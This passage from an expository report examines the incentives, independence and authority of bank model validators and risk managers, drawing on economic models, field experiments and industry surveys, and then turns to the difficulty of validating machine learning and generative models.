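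Each asset makes money in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. Both assets are worth the same on average, but asset 1 gains more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails. Before the trader chooses, everyone sees a signal that identifies the state correctly with probability p. If the signal favors asset 2, that asset succeeds with probability p and asset 1 with probability 1 − p, so asset 2 is the sound choice.

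The trader earns g₂ if asset 2 succeeds, a larger amount g₁ if asset 1 succeeds, and nothing if her asset fails. She therefore shares in the riskier asset's gains but not its losses. The risk manager earns h₂ or h₁ from a success and nothing from a failure. Approval also costs him, because it uses capital other traders could have used. He learns this cost after the trader has chosen, and approves if his expected pay exceeds it. If F(x) is the probability that the cost is below x, he approves asset 2 with probability F(p h₂) and asset 1 with probability F((1 − p) h₁).

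For each asset, the trader multiplies the chance of success by the chance of approval and by her pay. She picks the sound asset if

p F(p h₂) g₂ > (1 − p) F((1 − p) h₁) g₁

Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x. The signal is right 70% of the time, and the trader earns 1 from the sound asset and 4 from the riskier one. With no risk manager, she would expect 0.7 from the sound asset and 1.2 from the riskier one, so she would choose the riskier one.

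The trader now needs approval from a risk manager with flat pay, who earns 0.5 from either asset. He approves the sound asset 35% of the time and the riskier one 15% of the time. The trader expects 0.7 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.245 from the sound asset and 0.3 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.18 from the riskier one, so the prospect of his review improves her choice, leading her to propose the sound asset before he has rejected anything.

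If he instead earns 1 from the riskier asset, he approves it 30% of the time. The trader then expects 0.36 from it and proposes it. Owning shares in the employer could have a similar effect on a reviewer, including one who judges the safety of an AI system.

With these costs, the condition simplifies to (p / (1 − p))² > g₁h₁ / g₂h₂. When the signal is right 70% of the time, the left side is about 5.4, so flat pay for the risk manager stops working once the trader earns more than about 5.4 times as much from the riskier asset as from the sound one. If she earns four times as much, flat pay works only when the signal is right more than two-thirds of the time. Independent pay therefore protects a bank least when the evidence is ambiguous, as it might be after a small trial of online loans.

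Under flat pay in this model, the risk manager still earns something only when he approves an asset that succeeds, so flat pay differs from a fixed salary. If he earned the same whatever happened, approving an asset would only leave him worse off, and he would block every proposal. Real validators have professional pride, and their managers would object if they blocked everything. But the result is in tension with the 2011 advice that validators should have no stake in whether a model passes. A bank could avoid the problem by rewarding correct rejections as well as correct approvals, an option Landier and colleagues did not include.

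### The offer of a better job

A trader can rarely pay a risk manager directly, but may be able to help him get a better-paid job in the front office, the part of a bank that trades and deals with clients. Let w be the value of that help, which the trader gives only if he approves the riskier asset. The offer raises his chance of approving it from 0.15 to 0.15 + w, and costs the trader w each time he approves. Under flat pay, she therefore expects

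(0.15 + w) × (1.2 − w)

The best offer for her is w = 0.525. The risk manager then approves the riskier asset 67.5% of the time, and the trader expects 0.456.

| Risk manager's reward | Trader expects from the sound asset | Trader expects from the riskier asset | Trader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from either asset | 0.245 | 0.18 | Sound |
| 0.5 from the sound asset, 1 from the riskier one | 0.245 | 0.36 | Riskier |
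| 0.5 from either asset, plus a career offer of 0.525 for approving the riskier one | 0.245 | 0.456 | Riskier |

A much smaller offer is enough to make her prefer the riskier asset. It only has to exceed about 0.066, which is 13% of what the risk manager earns from a successful asset. Landier and colleagues also showed that career offers defeat independent review in more situations when there is a larger gap between what the trader and the risk manager earn from the riskier asset.

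They suggested charging more for capital when a trader picks an asset that the evidence counts against. In the example where the risk manager earns 1 from the riskier asset, a surcharge of 0.1 is just enough to bring the trader back to the sound one. The surcharge would have to exceed 0.36 to defeat the best career offer. A bank could similarly charge the lending division for extra capital against online loans until the developer refits the scorecard. The method works badly if the bank bases its charges on market prices when markets underestimate risk.

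Landier and colleagues offered anecdotes but no data. They noted that Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorized trades cost the French bank Société Générale about $7.7 billion, had once worked in its back office, which processes trades. The bank's inquiry mentioned "internal collusion" by an employee in the middle office, which monitors traders. These facts show that traders and the people who check them can be close, but not that anyone gave approval in exchange for a job.

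### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large field experiment tested whether reviewers become more honest when their incentives change. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

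In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test another system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy: the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

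Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution for factories under the new rules. So the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

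Six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the other factories. A few extreme readings at the other factories account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for the worst violations. Better reports changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. For the same reason, a validator needs influence as well as incentives.

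Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy pay, because they introduced all four together and had too few factories to test each one alone. The measures also depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee could keep the extra money if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks would be weaker if factories could still choose a lenient auditor the next year.

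There is some separate evidence that accuracy pay had an effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other factories. The evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomize this timing.

A bank could copy all of these measures. Someone outside the lending division would assign validators and pay them from a central budget, a second validator would repeat 20 of every 100 reviews, and accuracy would affect bonuses. But accuracy would be harder to measure than it is for a chimney reading, which an engineer can repeat ten days later. Two honest validators may disagree about why online borrowers default, and it could take a year of repayments to find out who was right.

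### Bias that flat pay does not remove

Auditors in Gujarat who reported measurements they had never taken must have known what they were doing. Moore and colleagues studied unintentional bias in three experiments published in 2010. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous accounting cases. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

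An imaginary client was enough to produce this difference, although the participants had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that experts had valued at $14 million. The advisers then gave a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. Some advisers had a fixed fee, some earned more if their client did well, and others hoped for future work from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their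 private estimates.

This suggests that a fixed salary would not be enough to keep the scorecard's validator objective if he thinks of the head of lending as his client. But the experiment had only about nine advisers in each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the bias appeared again. Advisers who had chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than those who never met them. Although 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, only 25% were that close.

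Other research suggests that pay does affect judgment. Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that experienced loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under more permissive pay schemes than under pay for performance. Because the participants also judged loans in their jobs, this is better evidence about bank staff than an experiment with members of the public.

Pay can also corrupt the data validators rely on. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loan officers whose pay rose with lending volume and whose bank based its lending decisions on data entered into its system. The officers increasingly made several attempts at an application to get it over the cut-off, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default. Staff at the bank in the scorecard example might do the same with an applicant who scores 590. The validator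 would have to examine the discarded attempts, because the final application would look normal.

### Reviewers who leave to join the people they reviewed

A validator who hopes to work for the head of lending is in a similar position to a credit analyst who hopes to work for a company they rate. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared ratings by analysts who later changed jobs with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before leaving. The researchers found no sign that these analysts inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation.

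*The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019) reports a similar pattern among analysts who forecast companies' profits and recommend shares. Analysts who went to work for a company they covered were more optimistic about it in their last year before joining than other analysts were.

Career prospects can also make reviewers more careful. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27% of them joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. The banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. When outside events raised the likelihood of a bank job by one standard deviation, analysts' accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

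However, Kempf also found favoritism toward particular banks. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's overall chance of a bank job, but optimism about one bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. She therefore argues that a ban on joining companies an analyst has recently rated would do less damage than one on joining any bank. The equivalent rule for validators would bar them from joining a unit within, say, two years of reviewing its models. The scorecard's validator could still move to the trading division or to another bank, and would have a reason to build a reputation for reviewing models well.

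### Review as a route into management

A majority of Fortune 500 companies systematically moved internal auditors into the departments they audited, according to a 2009 industry report cited in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015). Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then analyzed company data. Companies with this practice had significantly lower financial reporting quality than those without it, though the difference was smaller where internal audit had stable leadership or the board's audit committee supervised it closely.

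Ambition is only one possible explanation. If people spend two years in internal audit on the way to another job, a company's auditors will also be less experienced, so the problem could be their competence as much as their incentives.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to testing the effect of ambition. In the experiment, 79 experienced internal auditors assessed a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. The researchers varied whether internal audit was a route into management and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the committee. When internal audit was a route into management, auditors who reported to management assessed the risks more as management wanted than those who reported to the committee did. Otherwise, the reporting line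 made no significant difference to their risk assessments.

This result matters to the dispute about structure because it suggests that a reporting line has the most effect when the people at the top of it can offer the reviewer a career. But auditors also made more favorable recommendations about the investment, as management wanted, when they reported to the committee, which the researchers had not expected. The experiment therefore supports separation only in part.

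FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists several safeguards from the Institute of Internal Auditors for companies that want to keep rotating staff through internal audit. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head of internal audit, and should look closely at audits of the department where that person used to work and expects to return. At a bank, this would mean that once a validator has applied for a job in the lending division, someone else reviews that division's models.

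### The price of bad news

Reviewers may also keep quiet because bad news reflects badly on their earlier work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose loan officers both managed business borrowers and rated their risk each month on a five-point scale. The bank normally gave a borrower to a new officer after three years.

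During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, borrowers with the second-safest rating were no more likely to default than those with the safest, once the researchers adjusted for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same change appeared even when the officer kept the borrower, so the prospect of a successor's scrutiny was enough to cause it. Ratings from a computer formula, which officers could not adjust, showed no such pattern.

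Loan officers had good reason to hide problems. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed 15% fewer borrowers. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. A new officer could report bad news in the first six months without harming their career.

Loan officers were judging relationships they managed, so in this respect they were more like model owners than validators. But a validator who had to defend last year's review might also be more candid if a colleague were due to do the next one.

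Rotation also has drawbacks. *Costs of Job Rotation* argues that when nobody can verify what a loan officer knew, a bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both may make less effort. A detailed written record of each validation would reduce this problem, though the new validator would still need time to learn the model.

Accounting firms may punish reviewers for reporting problems that the reviewers did not cause. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, followed partners who had issued an adverse opinion on a US public company's internal controls, meaning they had identified a material weakness. These partners were more likely to lose the client to a colleague, and afterwards tended to have lower fees and less prestigious clients. The effects appeared stronger when the client was economically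 important. Some of the partners may have handled the audit badly in other ways, but their colleagues could still conclude that issuing an adverse opinion is bad for a career.

### Validators' own pay and prospects

Rules on pay for control staff cover only part of this problem. In 2010 guidance, US bank supervisors advised that bonuses for risk and control staff should depend mainly on how well they do their own jobs, and not substantially on the financial results of the units they review. A 2013 European Union directive similarly required banks to pay control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. In the model of the trader and the risk manager, such rules limit what the risk manager earns from the riskier asset, but they do not stop the trader from offering the risk manager a job.

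The prospect of a job in the lending division may tempt a validator more than a bonus does. Suppose a validator's $20,000 bonus is proportional to the whole bank's profit, and the online launch would raise that profit by 1%. Approving the scorecard would then add $200 to the bonus. A job in the lending division that pays $30,000 a year more would be worth 150 times as much in its first year. A bank that restricts bonuses but ignores transfers would therefore leave the larger incentive in place.

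How validators' pay compares with developers' therefore matters, because their skills are similar enough that many validators could presumably do a developer's job. If developers earn more and have better chances of promotion, able validators have a reason to leave and, until then, to stay friendly with the lending division. None of the studies described here followed model validators, so they don't show how validators' pay, rank and turnover compare with developers'.

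A bank could remove the gap by raising validators' pay and creating senior posts within validation. An extra $30,000 each for ten validators would cost $300,000 a year. The faulty scorecard in the earlier example cost about $3.6 million a year, so the raises would break even if they prevented one year of such losses every 12 years. Whether they would prevent any depends on how much of validators' silence comes from concern about their career prospects.

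Cutting the link between reviewers' pay and the business could drive away the best reviewers. After US rules stopped investment banks from tying research analysts' pay to investment banking revenue, the share of these banks' star analysts who left rose from 5.1% to 11.8%, according to research published by the Cato Institute. Stars were also more likely to leave than other analysts. The market for new share issues had slumped around that time, which may explain some of the departures. A bank that stops paying validators from lending profits would be wise to make up the lost pay.

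Personnel records could show whether validators behave like the rating analysts. For each validator who joined a business unit, a researcher would compare the severity of their findings on that unit's models in the year before the move with their findings elsewhere, and with other validators' findings on the same unit. One bank might have only one such move a year, which is too few to learn from, but a supervisor that collected the records of 50 similar banks would have about 250 after five years.

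## How often validators are overruled, and how

A validator who has every reason to report a fault can still be overruled. If a committee approves a model against the validator's advice and minutes the decision, anyone can count the override. But a business line can also get its way before or after the vote, and then nobody records an override.

### From the draft to the board

Suppose the scorecard's validator drafts a report advising against an online launch at a cut-off of 600, and the head of lending contests it at every stage. Lending, which is entitled to correct errors in the draft, replies that the 2,000 trial customers were unusual. The validator can't disprove this, so the final report calls the trial inconclusive and recommends launching with close monitoring. The committee follows that advice and approves the launch.

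If the validator holds firm, the two sides negotiate over how severe the finding is. If they agree on a medium rating in return for an early refit, as in the earlier example, the committee has little to overrule. The head of lending can also accept the finding but deny that it justifies rejecting the model. In Deloitte's 2014 survey, respondents named an average of six kinds of fault that justified rejection at banks and three at insurers. If a bank's policy lists poor performance but not unrepresentative data as grounds for rejection, the head of lending can point out that the scorecard performs well on branch loans.

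The committee can accept only part of the validator's advice. If the validator asks for a refitted scorecard by February and a cut-off of 620, the committee might approve the launch on condition that the developer meets the February deadline, but leave out the cut-off. The minutes then record a conditional approval. Where the business owner gives final approval, as at some insurers, the owner can decline the advice without a vote.

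A validator who loses in committee can escalate the dispute to the head of validation, who can take it to the chief risk officer, who can take it to the board. Each has to decide whether the dispute is worth pursuing. If validators record 60 serious findings a year and the chief risk officer will confront business heads over five, the other 55 have to be settled below that level.

Model risk teams may be reporting to less senior executives than before. According to ProSight (2026), they reported to the chief risk officer or a deputy at 54% of institutions in 2026, down from 61% a year earlier. More of them now report to the head of enterprise risk or operational risk. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. The head of model risk reported directly to the chief risk officer at 44% of these banks and one level lower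 at another 40%.

The OCC's withdrawn handbook suggested that banks write down how problems reach the board and, "when necessary, the OCC". But Risk.net's study of 44 banks, *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), found that many had no documented plan for the failure of a top-tier model, and that even some large lenders escalated breaches ad hoc.

### Exceptions and extensions

The head of lending can also ask to use the scorecard while the argument continues. US supervisors have always allowed some use before validation, but they changed the terms in 2026.

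| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Temporary exceptions, or validation that is not feasible, for example because data are scarce | "Certain circumstances", such as an urgent business need |
| Who grants an exception | Risk-control staff | Not specified |
| Deadline | A timeline for completing validation | Not specified |
| Other controls | Limits on use, or other controls that compensate for the uncertainty | Limits on use or closer monitoring, for example |
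| Model with significant deficiencies | No use, or very tight constraints, until someone resolves them | No equivalent |

Urgency can be a good reason to use a model before it is validated. If a recession has made the old scorecard useless, an unvalidated replacement may be safer. But the business line usually makes the claim of urgency, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not say who should check it. They do want the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations and inform the relevant people of them. A bank could then choose closer monitoring over a limit on use, but for a scorecard that predicts default within a year, monitoring reveals little in the first few months.

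Extensions can turn a temporary exception into a permanent one. Suppose the committee lets lending use the cut-off of 600 online for 90 days, long enough to make 5,000 loans. At the default rates in the earlier example, this costs the bank about $900,000. When the 90 days end, the refit isn't ready and the head of lending asks for 90 more. Refusing would now mean closing a live product, which is harder than delaying a launch. After three extensions the bank has lost the full $3.6 million, although nobody voted to accept a loss of that size and the model inventory still shows the exception as within its deadline.

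A bank can prevent this by measuring the age of every exception from its original date and sending each extension to a more senior person for approval. The OCC's handbook recommended setting parameters for exceptions as part of the bank's risk appetite. For example, a board might allow no more than ten open exceptions, and none older than six months. But more than a third of the banks in Deloitte's 2025 survey had no defined appetite for model risk. A bank also has to enforce its limits. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, which both collapsed in 2023, had let breaches of their own risk limits continue.

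### What the surveys count

The best figures on how often validators are overruled are old. In Deloitte's 2014 survey, 18% of respondents said their institution had approved a model in the previous two years against validators' advice to reject it or substantially repair it. The share was similar across industries. About 40% said no validation report had given such advice in that period (27% at banks and 58% at insurers). About 30% had trouble getting findings addressed. In Deloitte's 2011 survey, 14% said validators never rejected a model, and Deloitte thought one reason might be that validators knew less about the models than developers did.

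In its summary of the 2014 results, Deloitte wrote that institutions "often" did not follow advice to reject or substantially repair a model. The figures don't support "often", because they count institutions rather than models. Of the 96 institutions, about 17 reported an override, and about 58 had at least one report that could have been overruled. Suppose each of the 58 had ten such reports. If the 17 institutions overruled one report each, they overruled 3% of all such advice, and if they overruled all ten, they overruled 29%. In either case, the survey would show that 18% of institutions reported an override.

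The 18% is calculated from a group that also includes institutions where validators gave no advice to overrule. Among institutions that received such advice, about 30% overruled it at least once. If the 18% applied equally to banks and insurers, then about 25% of banks and 43% of insurers that received such advice overruled it. Insurers' validators may therefore have objected less often and been overruled more often when they did, though the 43% is based on about six insurers out of 14.

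Later surveys do not seem to have repeated the question. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said their institutions would pause a model already in use if a review gave a severe enough result. Others may restrict the model instead. These answers describe what respondents expect their institutions to do, and practice may differ. In the same survey, 14% said their institutions stop using a supplier that fails to meet model risk requirements, yet almost none had dropped one in the past three years.

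Some model problems may never lead to a dispute. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, banks validated 27% of their models only every five years, only once, or never. Deloitte expects model owners to make sure that findings get resolved, but at 52% of the banks the owner usually came from model development, and so may be deciding how quickly to correct their own work or a colleague's.

### Why silence can tell more than overrides

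An override shows that a validator had the competence to find a fault and the incentive to report it and stand by the advice until the vote, and lacked only the influence to win. If a bank's validators never advise against a model, the bank has not shown that they have competence, incentive or influence.

Suppose one model in ten needs major repair. Validators who catch every such fault would produce 40 clean reports in a row about 1.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 40). Those who catch 80% of the faults would do so 3.6% of the time, those who catch 40% would do so 20% of the time, and those who never report a serious fault would do so every time. A run of 40 clean reports is therefore more than five times as likely from validators who catch 40% of the faults as from those who catch 80%.

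Forty reviews is not unusual. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, small banks averaged 58 models and large ones 365, excluding a few with far more. The assumption that one model in ten needs major repair is also cautious compared with the ECB's inspections, which found serious faults in most of the models for household and small-business lending. But the result depends heavily on that assumption. If only one model in 50 needs major repair, perfect validators would pass 40 in a row 45% of the time. Some of the silent insurers in 2014 may also have validated only a few models.

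A validation report may also mention no faults because the validators got them fixed before writing it. If so, the bank's record of model versions should show the changes.

Overrides can even become rarer because the business has gained power. Suppose validators advise against ten models in one year and the committee overrules them on six. The next year they review ten similar models but object only to the four they expect the committee to reject, and it rejects all four. The override rate has fallen from 60% to zero, which would look like an improvement to a supervisor who tracked only overrides, but the bank is still using six models that its validators think are faulty.

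### Why firms that compete to be first stop checking

Business lines often want a quick approval because a competitor may act first. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) uses a mathematical model of trading firms to show how this pressure can make every firm drop its checks, although all would earn more if all kept them.

In their theory, an opportunity appears in the market, and some firms find it sooner than others. A trade gives every firm the same basic gain, plus or minus an amount that depends on how well the trade fits the firm's other risks. A firm that checks the fit makes only good trades, but the check takes time. The opportunity disappears once firms have made enough trades.

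Suppose a firm takes ten days on average to find the opportunity, a check takes two more, and the market has room for three trades for every ten firms. The basic gain is 1. Half the firms would gain another 2 from a good fit, and half would lose 2 from a bad one, so a good trade earns 3 and a bad one loses 1. A firm that finds the opportunity in time therefore expects 1 without checking and 1.5 with checking.

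If the opportunity lasts T days, a firm that skips the check finds it in time with probability 1 − e^(−T/10). A firm that checks has to find it two days earlier, so its probability is 1 − e^(−(T−2)/10). Checking is worthwhile if

1.5 × (1 − e^(−(T−2)/10)) > 1 − e^(−T/10)

This is true when the opportunity lasts longer than about 5.1 days, but how long it lasts depends on the other firms. If they all check, they act later and turn down half of what they find, and the opportunity lasts 11.2 days. If none of them checks, it is gone after 3.6 days. One firm's expected earnings are then:

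| This firm | All others check | No others check |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Skips the check | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. If they all check, none gains by stopping. If none of them checks, a firm that starts will arrive too late for most opportunities and earn less, even though they would all earn three times as much if they all checked.

Better market conditions can leave all firms worse off, as Bouvard and Lee also point out. If the basic gain rises from 1 to 1.7, a firm earns more by skipping the check (1.14) than by doing it (1.11), even when all the others check. Every firm therefore skips it and earns 0.51, less than the 0.90 each earned by checking in the ordinary market.

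In Bouvard and Lee's theory, nobody has a conflict of interest. A firm that skips the check is acting in its shareholders' interest, given what its competitors do, so changing reporting lines or bonuses would not help. Firms also decide whether to check before any opportunity appears, so their records would show missing reviews but no overrides. Bouvard and Lee therefore favor mandatory standards for risk management processes. They think capital requirements would not address the main problem and taxes on trading could do harm as well as good.

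The theory casts doubt on "urgent business need" as a reason to use a model before validation. A bank's need may be urgent because its competitors have skipped their own checks, and launching early then adds to the pressure on them. A standard that binds every bank could stop this, but the 2026 guidance is explicitly not enforceable.

Bouvard and Lee offer no data on how often such races happen. Their theory probably fits validators of trading models better than validators of scorecards, because lending differs from the market they describe. A market for personal loans does not close within days, and a borrower who overstates an income is a bad risk for any bank, whereas in their theory a trade that is bad for one firm may suit another.

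### When an override is right

Validators can be wrong, as they apparently were in the dispute that Hughes's team settled in the developers' favor. They can also be right about a model and still give poor advice about its use. Suppose the scorecard's validator wants to postpone the online launch for five months, until the refit is ready, which would cost the bank $1 million in profit. Launching now at a cut-off of 600 would cost about $1.5 million in extra defaults if the validator is right, and nothing extra if the trial customers were unusual. On these figures, the committee should launch if it thinks the validator has less than a two-thirds chance of being right.

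A launch at 620 would probably be better than either, since it would avoid most of the extra defaults and keep much of the profit. Committees that only accept or reject the validator's advice can easily miss such an option.

Managers are entitled to accept the validator's estimate and still decide that the profit is worth the risk, because deciding how much risk to take is their job. Rejecting the estimate itself is a technical judgment, and they need someone competent other than the head of lending to make it. When a committee overrules a validator, the minutes should state which of these it did and who is accountable for the result.

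A committee that overrules a validator can also agree in advance what would show that its decision was wrong. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures for models whose predictions take a long time to test. The committee could have the online cut-off rise automatically to 620 if more than a set share of the first 1,000 borrowers miss a payment within three months. The head of lending should readily accept this if the trial customers really were unusual.

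The agencies also told banks to track how often staff override a model's output. If they do so often, or consistently get better results by doing so, the model probably needs revision. The agencies did not suggest the same analysis for decisions to overrule validators, but a bank could easily do it. Suppose that over five years a committee approves 20 models that its validators wanted to reject. The validators may be too strict if three of those models later cause serious losses, but if 15 do, the board should ask why the committee keeps overruling the validators.

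## Whether validators can understand machine learning models

A validator has to find a fault in a model before a committee can overrule the finding. A validator can read all of a points-based scorecard on one page, but machine learning models, which find patterns in data with less guidance from the developer, are often far too large for that.

### From a scorecard to boosted trees

The developer might replace the scorecard with boosted trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and adds or subtracts points for each final group. Boosting fits each new tree to the earlier trees' errors and adds up the results. A model of 500 trees with eight final groups each contains 4,000 values. A neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, may contain many more.

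The old scorecard was a short equation, so the validator could point to the row for income and ask why $10,000 of unverified income earned 12 points. The new model uses income in hundreds of decision trees, in combination with other inputs, so she has no single row to question.

She can still change an input and see how the score changes. If a 20% higher income adds 15 points, an applicant who would score 590 with their true income can get a loan by overstating it by 20%. She can also compare predicted and actual defaults for online loans, and would find the 120 defaults as easily as before. These tests take statistical skill and knowledge of online lending, but little knowledge of trees.

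Understanding the model itself takes a specialist, though developers can make it easier. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend comparing a complex model with simpler ones to see whether the complexity improves predictions. They also describe models that add up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs. Such a model with 30 inputs has at most 30 single effects and 435 pair effects. The developer can drop all but the strongest few, and the validator can plot each one that remains.

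Validation is also difficult because many different models can fit the same loans about equally well. If the developer refits a model with a new random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), the trees may change. Two versions could both predict a 3% default rate for branch loans but disagree about many applicants near the cut-off. Sudjianto and Zhang want validators to refit models with other seeds and samples, which requires them to know how to run and alter the developer's code. The bank could then refer applicants to a loan officer when the versions disagree about them.

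Agreement between versions of a model is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they can all make the same error. For example, ten versions might predict between 55 and 66 defaults on 2,000 online loans when the actual number is 120, because all ten learned from incomes that branch staff had checked.

Developers often answer questions about a complex model with a separate tool that explains its scores afterwards. One popular tool, SHAP, takes the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that such tools only approximate the model and may explain it inaccurately.

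For example, suppose the model deducts 40 points only when an applicant has both a low income and a new job. For an applicant with both, SHAP attributes 20 points of the loss to each input if the reference is a high earner in an old job. If the reference is a low earner in an old job, SHAP attributes all 40 points to the new job. The first explanation could also mislead the applicant, who would gain 40 points, not 20, by staying in the job.

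A validator can test an explanation by changing the applicant's job in the data and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies. This takes some knowledge of how the tool calculates. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to check, because they must give specific reasons for refusing credit. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that a model's opacity did not excuse them from this requirement.

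Finally, a bank may retrain a machine learning model every month, so a yearly review would cover one version in 12. If a careful validation takes eight weeks, the next version arrives before the validator has finished. The validator can instead review the retraining procedure and set tests that every version must pass. The bank might release a version automatically if it changes at most 2% of the previous version's decisions on a fixed set of 10,000 applicants. Twelve such releases could change up to 24% of decisions in a year, so the validator should also compare each version with the last one that a person fully reviewed. Designing these controls takes software engineering skills that a validator trained on scorecards may not have.

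### What supervisors and banks report

Surveys suggest that many financial firms do not fully understand the AI they use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used. The two regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The 24% covers only third-party systems, so it does not show that understanding has fallen since 2024.

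According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Limited transparency held back the use of outside AI at 34% of respondents. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. The full survey relied on self-reports from 105 firms, which the regulators did not present as representative of the industry.

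*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a strong increase in euro area banks' uses of AI between 2023 and 2024. The ECB (2025) learned from workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection that few banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. Banks relied on regular monitoring, expert reviews and their ordinary controls for models. These may be enough for a model that changes once a year, but a bank that retrains monthly would struggle to test every version by hand.

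There is less evidence about staff. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, describes the lack of AI expertise as a "critical barrier" to deployment. Banks that can't find people to build these models will probably also struggle to find people to validate them. The Risk.net study of 44 banks found model risk teams taking on AI work without more resources. But none of these surveys measured how many validators could rebuild a boosted-tree model or test a neural network, so the size of the skills gap among validators is unknown.

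### Generative models from outside developers

DIGIT reported that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the UK survey. Suppose the bank buys a language model to read online applicants' payslips and summarize their incomes for loan officers. The supplier does not disclose the training data or the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. So the validator cannot refit the model or find out whether the supplier trained it on the documents the bank uses to test it.

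Even with access to the data, a full check would be unrealistic. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of training data on this scale. They also think explaining a generative model's overall behavior would take considerable research.

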